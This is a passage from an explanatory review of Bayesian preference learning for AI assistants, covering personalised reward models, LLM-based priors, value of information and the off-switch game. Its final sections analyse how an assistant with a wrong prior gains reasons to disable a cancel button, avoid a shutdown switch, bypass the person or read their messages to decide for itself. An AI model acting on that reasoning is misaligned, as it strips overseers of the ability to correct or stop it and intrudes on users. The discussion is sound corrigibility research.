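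Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from personal weights. They split each user's weights into a population part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, another large collection of comparisons, setting the personal part to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, although half of the 200 users had made at least 225 comparisons. For new users, estimating a personal part from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and further comparisons only brought it back to the population model's level. Varying the number of components between 1 and 20 made no difference.

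One possible explanation, based on the shrinkage formula, is that people differ little compared with the randomness in their choices, so the population average is close to the best estimate for everyone. The method did find personal differences when they were large. In a simulated population with strongly conflicting tastes, a user's own weights predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared set predicted only 52%. Eldagla and colleagues therefore say that their results don't rule out weaker preferences, or preferences that their model can't express. They also kept the underlying language model fixed, while Lee and colleagues retrained theirs. A model trained to predict what people like on average may not record the features on which people differ. The evidence so far suggests that a few weights per user are easy to learn, but it doesn't show that those weights capture much of how real people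 differ.

### What pooled data hide

All of these methods need to know which choices came from the same person. Without that information, a learner can only fit one utility function to everybody's choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the data, such as who is choosing. They prove that a standard preference learner, trained on comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over the options it could face.

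Suppose 60% of a café's customers like dairy best and the other 40% can't digest milk. Their maximum prices are:

| Drink | 60% of customers | 40% of customers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy latte | £4 | £0 | £2.40 |
| Oat latte | £3 | £3 | £3.00 |
| Black coffee | £2 | £2 | £2.00 |

If customers compare only the two lattes and make no mistakes, the dairy latte wins 60% of the time. The learner ranks it first, even though the oat latte is worth more on average, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly a customer prefers the winner.

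When customers compare all three drinks equally often, the dairy latte still wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda count is 0.6. The oat latte wins 40% against the dairy latte and 100% against black coffee, so its Borda count is 0.7. It moves into first place even though nobody's tastes have changed. If the third drink had been a dairy cappuccino that the majority ranked between the two lattes, the dairy latte would have stayed in front. The ranking of two drinks therefore depends on which other drinks the designer included, and the designer can't tell this from the fitted utilities.

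Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, even to students who need it.

Their remedy is to learn a distribution of utilities for each option instead of one number. The dairy latte would get a 60% chance of being worth £4 and a 40% chance of being worth nothing, so a cautious assistant could avoid recommending it to strangers. They applied this to a dataset in which some annotators judged how helpful a chatbot's answers were and others judged how harmless they were. Scoring each answer by the low end of its distribution made the reward model significantly less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get round safety training.

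*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) points out that separate distributions for each item don't show which values belong to the same person. Suppose half the customers value a dairy latte and a dairy cappuccino at £4 each and an oat latte at nothing, and the other half value only the oat latte, also at £4. Each drink then has the same distribution. But the two dairy drinks together are worth £8 to half the customers and nothing to the rest, while a dairy latte and an oat latte together are worth £4 to everyone. A learner with only the separate distributions can't tell these bundles apart.

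Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues instead look for a set of complete reward functions, one for each hidden group, without knowing who belongs to which. They start with many random candidates and put the recorded comparisons in random order. They discard the candidates that get the first comparison wrong, then those that get the second wrong, and so on, skipping any comparison that every remaining candidate gets wrong. The survivor depends on which comparisons came early, so repeating the process with new orders selects candidates that suit different groups. They then make small random changes to the survivors to produce the next set of candidates.

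They prove that if people make no mistakes, the best policy for each group is among those this search is meant to find. With real data, a careless answer near the top of the order could have the same effect as a minority's preference. Records of who made each choice would help tell the two apart, because mistakes tend to be scattered across people, while a minority's preferences recur in the same people.

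### People unlike the population

Even a correct hierarchical prior gives worse estimates for some people than no pooling would. In the coffee example with τ and σ both at £1, suppose each customer reports one figure. Using that figure alone gives an average squared error of 1, and shrinkage cuts it to 0.5. But shrinkage increases the expected squared error for about one customer in twelve, those whose real maximum is more than about £1.73 from the population average.

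The effect also lasts longer for unusual people. Someone with a maximum of £5 has to report nine figures before the pull towards £4 falls to 10p on average, while someone with a maximum of £9 has to report 49.

A better description of the population can reduce this error. Suppose the chain finds that 98% of customers follow the original distribution and 2% come from a much wider one, with the same average and a standard deviation of £3. After four figures averaging £9, the original prior gives an estimate of £8. The mixture gives about £8.85, because it assigns a 98% probability to the customer belonging to the wider group. Chajewska and Koller suggested that when someone's answers are very improbable under the population model, the interviewer could ask further questions to find out whether the person is unusual or has made a mistake.

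None of this helps someone whose unusual preference is excluded by the prior. The nurse who works four days and then rests for two follows a six-day cycle. If the chain describes customers by three weekly curves, no set of weights produces that cycle, so the nurse's real preference has zero prior probability. A designer who chooses the number of components by average accuracy will tend to leave out a curve for it, because a pattern that matters to one customer in a thousand hardly affects the average. Reserving a little prior probability for individual departures from the shared curves would make it possible for the assistant to learn the nurse's preference, although it would still need many observations.

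Restricting the weights can also make some people's preferences impossible to represent. The *LoRe* method doesn't allow negative weights, so with a single component it can't represent someone who dislikes what others like. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulated population, its accuracy with one component was 51%, about the same as guessing, while a method that allowed negative weights reached 89%. With a second component, *LoRe* was about as accurate as the other method, because one component could represent liking something and the other disliking it.

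There is little direct evidence about real minorities, since most experiments report averages over all users or use groups that the researchers constructed. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues trained language models on groups with conflicting preferences. Their method learns a separate reward function for each group and then optimises for whichever group is worst off. It improved the win rate for minority groups by over 33% compared with training on a single reward function, without making the majority worse off. This suggests that training on a single reward function had sacrificed the minority's preferences unnecessarily.

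However, personalising badly can be worse than not personalising at all. In Lee and colleagues' tests on very diverse simulated users, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues reached 94.4% for the users it was trained on but only 81.1% for new users, well below the shared model's 90.5%. The prior fitted to the training users evidently did not generalise to the new ones.

### What people have already arranged

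An assistant may have evidence about people's preferences before it sees anyone choose. Rohin Shah, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues developed this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). In their main example, someone tells a robot to go to a door, and the shortest route passes through a vase. The instruction doesn't mention the vase, but people have been walking around the room for some time and would probably have broken it by now if they didn't care about it.

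The method treats the current state, *s*<sub>0</sub>, as the result of *T* steps of human behaviour that the robot didn't see. Its likelihood under a reward function *R* adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to it:

$$P(s_0 \mid R) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid R)$$

The probability of each history comes from a choice model like the Boltzmann rule, together with a model of how actions change the room. Bayes' rule then gives a distribution over reward functions, which can serve as the prior for whatever the robot learns next.

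Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 10% chance of breaking it on any given day, and someone who does care has a 1% chance. After 30 days, the vase has about a 4% chance of still being intact in the first case and 74% in the second. A robot that started with even odds and sees the intact vase after 30 days should be about 95% confident that the person cares, even if it didn't watch them during that time.

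The inference works only for states that would be unlikely without some effort. A vase on a high shelf that nobody passes would be intact whether or not anyone tried to protect it, so the robot learns nothing from it. The robot also has to know how long people have been acting on the room. If the person moved in yesterday, the intact vase raises the odds by only a tenth.

The main assumption is that people have been able to arrange the world to suit themselves. An espresso machine in someone's kitchen is good evidence that they like coffee if they bought it, but weak evidence if it came with the flat. In an office kitchen, the employer may have chosen the machine for its price, and the staff may put up with it because they have no say. An assistant that ignored these limits on choice would mistake what people had to accept for what they want.

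## Using a language model as the prior

People also reveal what they want in what they write, as Stuart Russell, who worked on inverse reinforcement learning with Andrew Ng, pointed out in a 2020 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. We learn about other people partly from novels, where we see characters make choices and sometimes find out why. Russell thought machines could build "a general prior about human preferences" from such material and then refine it for each person.

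A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This training produces something close to what Russell described, although nobody built language models for this purpose. The café chain needed records from hundreds of customers to fit its hierarchical prior, but the owner of a new café with no records can ask a language model what customers are likely to want.

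### Why weekends are more likely than 48 arbitrary hours

A weekend is 48 of the 168 hours in a week. In books and on websites, people often write that someone does something at weekends, but they almost never list 48 unrelated hours. A model trained to predict such text will therefore give "she pays more for coffee at weekends" a much higher probability than the same sentence with an arbitrary list of 48 hours in place of "at weekends".

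*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped by the problem they are trained to solve* explains how this affects a model's answers. By Bayes' rule, the best continuation of a text depends on how well it fits what came before and on how common it is in general. If the text describes someone's choices and the continuation explains them, the explanation's frequency in text acts as its prior probability.

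The paper argues that language models favour common outputs even in tasks with only one right answer, such as decoding a simple cipher. This bias is a fault in a decoder, but a preference learner needs one like it when a few purchases fit many explanations equally well.

A language model also helps with the choice of vocabulary, which a simplicity prior leaves to the designer. Goodman wanted people to project the predicates they had often projected before, and a model trained on text provides a rough measure of how often people use each one. "Weekend" is far more common than "shiftend", for example. "Day off" is common too, so learning the preferences of the nurse with the six-day cycle no longer depends on the designer having thought of shift work. Unlike Solomonoff's prior, a language model can also run on a computer.

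But how often people write about a preference is only loosely related to how many people have it. They describe a memorable coffee on holiday more often than the one they buy every Tuesday, and rarely mention preferences that everyone takes for granted.

### Suggesting hypotheses

A designer can use the language model only to suggest hypotheses and their initial weights, and use Bayes' rule for the learning. The assistant asks the model what might affect the price someone will pay for coffee, and how likely each possibility is. The assistant then turns each suggestion into a rule that predicts the person's choices, and updates the weights as it observes those choices.

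Suppose the assistant can see the nurse's shifts in a calendar. The model gives a probability of 60% to a different price at weekends, 35% to one price all week and 5% to a different price on days off. Over eight days, the nurse reports £5 on four days off and £3 on four working days, which include a Saturday and a Sunday. If each report has a 90% chance of following the pattern and is otherwise a random price from the ten, "days off" ends up about 700 times as probable as "weekends", despite starting out one-twelfth as probable. The model's poor initial weights did little harm, but if it had left out "days off", the assistant would have had only two wrong hypotheses to choose from.

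The language model can look at the person's choices before proposing hypotheses about what they want, but the prior weights on those hypotheses should be the ones it would have given without seeing the choices. Otherwise, the assistant counts the same evidence twice, once in the weights and once in the likelihood. Kevin Ellis separates proposing from weighting in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), where a language model proposes concepts in words and a separate prior, estimated from people's judgements, weights them.

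*PREDICT* (2024) infers preferences, stated in words, from a person's behaviour. A language model proposes a preference, generates the behaviour that would follow from it, and revises the proposal until the generated behaviour closely matches what the person did. The method also splits compound preferences into parts, so "a quiet café with oat milk" would become two preferences. It checks these against several examples of the person's behaviour, since many preferences would explain any single choice.

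The set of proposals can also grow as evidence comes in. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues studied this in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), using a game in which people guess what word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. Their program proposed words using statistics about which letters occur together, not a large language model, then discarded those that would make the player's moves irrational. If the player had put together "ear", for example, it might propose "bear" and "pear". The program was about as accurate as exact Bayesian inference over hundreds of words, with far less computation, and it matched people's guesses better. It also made some of the same mistakes as people when the first few letters were misleading. A preference learner that generates hypotheses this way could be similarly misled by a person's first few purchases.

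### Choosing the next question

A language model can also ask people what they want. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes, then predicted their answers to new questions. The 388 participants said which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some participants open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and made up examples for others to judge. The rest wrote a description of their preferences instead.

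GPT-4's interviews led to better predictions than the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the measure also counted speed of learning. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three domains, though the difference for moral questions could have been due to chance. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less. They disagreed with each other enough that a model couldn't have predicted everyone well from a general prior alone.

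In that study, GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating how much it would learn from them. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, added the calculation. Their assistant has to find out which of ten products a shopper wants. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 suggests eight yes-or-no questions.
2. For each question and each product, GPT-4 judges which answer a shopper who wants that product would give.
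3. The program calculates how uncertain it would be, on average, after hearing the answer to each question.
4. It asks the question that would leave the least uncertainty, then removes the products that conflict with the answer.

The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, written *H*. If *x* is the product the shopper wants and *a* the answer, the program picks the question *q* that minimises

$$\sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H\big(P(x \mid q, a)\big)$$

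With ten equally likely products, the entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits. Asking about a property that five of them share reduces it to 2.3 bits. Asking about a property that only one has leaves 2.9 bits on average, because the answer will probably be no.

In 150 shopping tasks, this method found the right product more often than two ways of simply prompting GPT-4 to ask good questions. It did better after three questions than they did after four. The test favoured the method because GPT-4 also simulated the shoppers and was likely to interpret the product descriptions the same way the assistant did.

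Here the language model supplied the questions and the likelihoods, while the prior was uniform over the ten products. The likelihoods were all zero or one, so a single careless answer would permanently rule out the right product. Allowing a small chance of error in each answer would let later answers raise that product's probability again.

### Leaving the whole inference to the model

The simplest approach is to put the person's past choices into the conversation and ask for a recommendation. The designer specifies no hypotheses and no weights. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026), a review of machine learning as Bayesian inference, describes why this might work. Suppose the training text came from many kinds of source, and *z* is the kind. The best prediction of the next word then averages over the kinds, weighted by how probable the text so far makes each one:

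$$P(\text{next word} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_z P(\text{next word} \mid z)\,P(z \mid \text{text})$$

If *z* is the kind of person making the choices, a model that predicts those choices well has to update its probabilities for the different kinds of person, even though nobody programmed it to use Bayes' rule. According to the review, real models pass only some of the tests for Bayesian prediction. For instance, the order of the examples in a conversation affects their predictions when it shouldn't.

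*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models update their beliefs about what a user wants. It adapted a flight-booking task from *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), in which a program infers people's preferences from what they say. In each of five rounds of the adapted task, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user can like or dislike higher values of each feature, strongly or weakly, or not care, which gives 624 possible users. For comparison, a Bayesian assistant starts with equal weight on all 624 and updates exactly.

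After each round, the researchers tested the assistants on new sets of flights. Guessing at random would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

Most of the models learned little after the first round, and giving Gemma 30 rounds didn't help. Telling Gemma what the Bayesian assistant had inferred about the user didn't improve its recommendations either, so part of the problem was using beliefs, not only forming them.

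Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, it recommended whatever the Bayesian assistant would have, including its wrong guesses. After five rounds, Gemma reached 61% accuracy with the first kind of training and 76% with the second. The Bayesian assistant is often wrong in the early rounds, but its guesses are better examples of how to learn from evidence because they follow from what is known at that point, while the right answers often don't. The training also carried over to choosing products in a simulated web shop, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 54% to 73%.

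The results were different with 500 real people as users. The untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Qiu and colleagues think this is because most people have predictable preferences, such as for cheaper flights, which the models can guess without learning anything about the individual. The simulated users were as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones, so such guesses didn't help with them. Untrained models may therefore have a useful prior and still be poor at updating it. Such an assistant would serve typical people well but keep treating unusual people as typical.

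In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what the training had changed inside Gemma. The version trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. They could read estimates of the user's preferences from the internal activity of both versions. They then replaced some of this activity with a pattern typical of users who strongly liked or disliked one feature, and checked whether the recommendation changed when the Bayesian assistant's would have. The version trained on guesses responded correctly 77% of the time and the version trained on right answers 52%, where chance is about 50%. The version trained on right answers had learned something about the user, but its recommendations seemed to depend little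 on what it had learned.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and the trained ones were small. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether models trained to reason at length would update better or gain as much from this training, so the figures are a poor guide to how the best models of late 2026 would perform. The experiments do show that a model can know a lot about people in general without being able to learn about a particular person.

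### Whether the prior matches people

An assistant that chooses for someone it knows nothing about reveals its prior. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked three models to choose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf, in 240 different pairs. They fitted the Boltzmann rule to the models' choices. Dividing the weight on a feature by the weight on price gives the amount the model would pay for that feature. The researchers compared these amounts with a 2015 study of people's preferences for rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. All figures are in Hong Kong dollars per night:

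| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 241 |
| One floor higher | 22 | 8 | 11 | 18 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 721 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 68 |
| Smartphone for guests | 164 | 1,287 | 377 | 12 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 378 |

All three models undervalued the view and overvalued the club and cancellation. Some of this comes from the prompt, which described the club's breakfast and evening cocktails at some length. When the researchers cut that description, Llama's valuation of the club fell from 1,874 to 864. A hotel could therefore make an assistant willing to pay more for a feature by writing more about it.

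The differences for individual features are less certain than they look in the table. When the researchers swapped the order of the two rooms, GPT-4o's figure for the view rose from 116 to 365, and Gemini's for the smartphone rose from 12 to 160. Tastes may also have changed since 2015, especially for a borrowed smartphone. But the models overvalued the club and cancellation in either order, and adjusting for inflation made little difference. Several smaller models tended to choose whichever room came first, so their choices did not yield sensible prices.

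A few facts about the user greatly changed the models' choices. In the 2015 study, business travellers would pay 513 for club access and leisure travellers 411. When the prompt described a business traveller, the models' figures for club access ranged from 9,746 to 14,162, at least three times the price of the most expensive room. When it described a student, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, and the other two models did so more than 95% of the time.

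The descriptions went further than "business traveller" and "student", so this result isn't clear evidence of stereotyping. The business traveller's company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable, while the student wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Someone who doesn't pay has little reason to care about the price, and dividing by a price weight close to zero produces enormous figures. The experiment shows that models can follow a description to an extreme, but it doesn't show what they would infer from someone's job alone.

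Past choices also had a strong effect on the models. After three examples in which the user picked the more expensive room, the models would pay 6 to 10 times as much for the club as before. That is a large change for three choices, since the more expensive rooms may have been better. Three examples of choosing the cheaper room brought the models closest to the human averages. This doesn't show that they had learned about the user, because someone who always picks the cheaper room probably isn't average.

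In his interview, Russell imagined a machine that finds out someone is a vegan and voted for President Trump, and tries to resolve "these two contradictory facts". The facts are compatible, and seem contradictory only because few people fit both descriptions. A machine whose prior links diet to politics will guess better on average, but worse about this person. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) found that GPT-4 was especially likely to exaggerate a group's typical traits when it imitated people from political or marginalised groups.

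The average also leaves out some people's preferences. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. The models represented some groups poorly, including people over 65 and widowed people, and asking a model to answer as a member of a group didn't solve the problem. Those models are now old, and newer ones may represent different groups poorly. But some people still write much less than others, and developers still adjust models after the initial training using judgements from people who may not be typical.

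A prior also needs the right spread. It is *calibrated* if about 70% of the things to which it gives a probability of 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose a model correctly predicts that the most the café chain's new customers will pay at weekends is £4 on average, but behaves as if their maximums had a standard deviation of 20p instead of £1. For the customer whose four figures averaged £6, the estimate would then be £4.28 instead of £5.60, because the assistant would mistake an unusual taste for a run of errors.

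Language models may be overconfident when they learn about users. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that both trained versions of Gemma put more probability on their first choice than the Bayesian assistant did. The uncertainty of the version trained on the assistant's guesses matched the assistant's more closely (a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the other version). These results come from one small model in one task, so they are weak evidence of how well models are calibrated about real people.

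Language models also contain assumptions about how people choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models tested predicted more rational choices between gambles than people actually make. But when the models inferred what someone wanted from their choices, their inferences were close to those people made, because people also assume that others are rational. A model that matches human judgement may therefore repeat human mistakes, such as treating a price influenced by an anchor as a true preference.

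### Letting people correct the prior

One way to address these problems is for the assistant to state its prior openly. It could tell the nurse, a new customer, "I'm assuming you'll pay about £3 on weekdays and £5 at weekends," and the nurse could answer that days off matter rather than weekends. The assistant might learn as much from that answer as from weeks of purchases. The method in *Using large language models to suggest informative prior distributions in Bayesian regression analysis* similarly gives statisticians a set of numbers that they can inspect before using it as a prior. The paper warns against relying on language models alone.

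This works only if the model acts on its stated beliefs. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate how much the user cared about each feature, then calculated which flight those ratings implied. The implied flight matched the one the model recommended only 46% of the time for untrained Gemma and 53% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If a user corrected such a model's stated beliefs, its recommendations might not change.

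The designer can avoid this by having a separate program choose the flight from the stated beliefs. Doing so also made most of the untrained models more accurate. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 48%, and Gemini's from 51% to 57%. But someone has to specify how preferences lead to choices, which is easy for four features of a flight and much harder for a web shop with many different products.

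The designer could also take only the hypotheses from the language model and fit their weights to data about real people. The model would supply the hypotheses that weekends, days off and cold weather matter, and the café chain's records would show how often they do. The hotel study suggests that this is sensible, since all three models gave positive values to the features people like but often got the amounts badly wrong.

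Stating the prior also benefits privacy. Li and colleagues warn that a little information about someone can be enough to predict many of their other characteristics. A person who sees what an assistant has inferred can object to it, even if the inference is correct.

But people's corrections can be wrong. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. For email addresses, predictions based on people's written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made without any information about the person, though the difference may have been due to chance. An assistant should therefore treat a correction as strong evidence about what someone wants, but revise its conclusion if their later choices contradict the correction.

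## How the prior decides when an assistant asks, acts or defers

Ramachandran and Amir showed that a learner that will get no further evidence should act on the average of its hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. But an assistant can usually ask the person first, or propose an action and wait for an objection. Whether it should depends on how uncertain it is, and early on that uncertainty comes almost entirely from the prior.

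### What a question is worth

The *value of information* is how much better an assistant expects to do if it learns something before acting. Suppose it can buy a cup at price *p* for someone whose maximum is θ. Buying gains the person θ − *p*, and not buying gains them nothing. An accurate answer about θ is then worth

$$\text{VOI} = E[\max(\theta - p,\ 0)] - \max(E[\theta] - p,\ 0)$$

The first term is the expected gain if the assistant asks and buys only when the cup is worth its price. The second is the expected gain if it decides without asking.

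Suppose a cup costs £4 on Saturday, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the most the person would pay is £5 and a 40% chance that it is £3. If the assistant buys without asking, the person gains £1 in the first case and loses £1 in the second, an average gain of 20p. If it asks first, it can buy only when the maximum is £5, which raises the average gain to 60p, so asking is worth 40p. If the interruption is as bad for the person as losing 20p, the assistant should ask.

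If the assistant were 90% sure that the maximum was £5, the question would be worth only 10p, and it should buy the cup without asking. With these prices, it should ask whenever that probability is between 20% and 80%. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question, though. If the cup cost £2, the assistant should buy it whichever maximum was right, so it would gain nothing by asking.

The hypothesis space strongly affects how often an assistant asks. Suppose every cup costs £4, and the person will pay at most £3 on weekdays and £5 at weekends. One offer arrives each day, starting on a Monday, and each comes at an hour of the week that the assistant hasn't seen before. The assistant gives equal weight to all the hypotheses in its space and considers only the cup on offer when deciding whether to ask.

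| Space | Questions before it stops asking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-price | 1 | turns down every weekend cup, which costs the person £2 a week |
| Weekday/weekend | 2 | right every day |
| Hourly | 168 | right every day, but the questions cost £33.60 over 24 weeks |
| Equal mixture of all three | 3 | right every day |

With the mixture as its prior, the assistant asks on Monday and Tuesday. After two answers of £3, the hourly space has a probability of 5%, so a question on Wednesday is worth only 10p. On Saturday a question is worth 79p, because the one-price space predicts £3 and the other two allow any price. The answer of £5 rules out the one-price space, and after that no question is worth 20p.

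An assistant that also considered later cups would ask more readily at the start, since one answer can improve many decisions. But if each dated hour has its own independent price, an answer helps with only one cup, so the assistant would keep asking for as long as it served the person.

A prior can also be too narrow without ruling out any hypothesis. The overconfident model in the last section predicted that new customers would pay £4 on average at weekends, with a standard deviation of 20p. The true standard deviation was £1. For a £3.70 cup, asking is worth about 27p, but the model's estimate would be below 1p. An assistant using this model would buy the cup for every new customer without asking, although 38% of them would value it at less than its price.

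### The off-switch game

A person who can stop an assistant gives it information in much the same way as one who answers a question. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this with a robot that is considering an action. The action is worth *U* to the person. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a prior over it. The robot's payoff is the person's utility:

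| Robot's choice | If the person presses the switch | If the person doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | *U* | *U* |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(*U*) be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between the expected payoff from waiting and the better of its other two options:

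$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\ 0)$$

A rational person lets the action go ahead only if it does them good, so the first term becomes *E*[max(*U*, 0)]. If *U* is θ − *p*, this is the same formula as for the coffee question, and waiting is worth 40p in the Saturday example. The incentive is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, so even a robot that is 99% sure of its plan has a small reason to wait.

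Waiting for the person to decide helps only if their decision carries information about *U*. If lightning hit the switch instead, and was as likely to do so during a good action as during a bad one, waiting would never be better than the robot's best alternative.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the coffee drinker follows the Boltzmann rule from the first section, so they make the right decision 88% of the time when £1 is at stake. If the assistant is 60% sure of £5, waiting is then worth 48p on average, compared with 20p for buying at once. If it is 95% sure, waiting is worth 83p and buying 90p, so it buys without waiting. In this example, the assistant defers only when its best guess is less reliable than the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't let a toddler switch it off on the way to preschool.

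They also derive the incentive for a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

The slope π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as it gets better, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it just as often, but at random.

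In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and help less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls this a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is hardly any use.

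### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

The theorem assumes that the assistant's prior is right. Suppose the assistant considers only maximums of £5 or more, while the person's real maximum is £3. Every hypothesis then implies that a £4 cup is worth buying. When the person cancels the order, the assistant can interpret this only as a mistake, and will interpret the hundredth cancellation the same way. It calculates that waiting can only lose value, so it has a reason to disable the cancel button.

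In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed several cases of this kind to show that such a system may not be *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. In his basic game, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error that turns the −50 into 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The chance that the system is faulty and the risky action is worth −50 is therefore 5%, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the system does more harm than good on average.

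Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty system calculates that shutting down would lose value. Carey then considers several repairs:

- A hard-coded rule makes the system shut down when ordered to. The person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys, which raises the expected value to 0.9. But if the system can avoid the situation in which the switch works, the faulty version does so.
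- A large reward for shutting down removes the reason to avoid the switch, but a system without the fault then shuts itself down too.
- A reward equal to whatever the system would have gained by continuing is meant to make it indifferent to being shut down. This works if avoiding the switch has a small cost and fails if it brings a small benefit.

These cases involve an error in the reward function, but Carey notes that an error in the prior would cause the same problems. He chose the numbers to illustrate the problem, so they aren't estimates of how often real systems would fail. The cases do show that the off-switch theorem gives no protection against the errors for which people most need an off switch. Carey argues that shutdown should depend on something easier to get right than a whole prior, such as one small module that engineers have verified. His examples show that even this isn't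 enough if the rest of the system can bypass the module.

### When the person knows less than the assistant

The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action will do. But an assistant may have read a café's reviews when the person hasn't, and only the person knows how badly they slept. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines cases in which each side sees only part of the situation.

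In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. It can see whether the code is legacy or modern, but only the person knows which version of the operating system they have. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

| Person's system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The assistant then bypasses the person half the time, even though the person is rational, both sides want the same thing and nobody's prior is wrong.

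The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the person which type of code it has. The person can then make the right decision in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell them everything it has observed.

However, partial improvements in information or communication can make the assistant wait less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. If the person knows the full number, the best policy is to wait for only one of the two types of code. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person gets fewer chances to intervene. In another construction, allowing the assistant one extra message changes it from always waiting to almost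 never waiting. More information can't lower the payoff if both sides play optimally, but a designer who worries that the prior may be wrong still has a reason to object, because the person can't correct decisions that the assistant makes without waiting.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) calls this the most general version of the off-switch game. It adds an explicit test of whether the assistant ends up switched off if it waits and the person orders it to stop.

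### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limit of their model. The person's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

The coffee example shows how this could happen. Deferring to a person who is right 88% of the time was worth 48p. If the assistant could disable the cancel button and learn the cup's exact value by reading the person's messages, it would expect to gain 60p. It would therefore prefer to resist unless reading the messages cost more than 12p.

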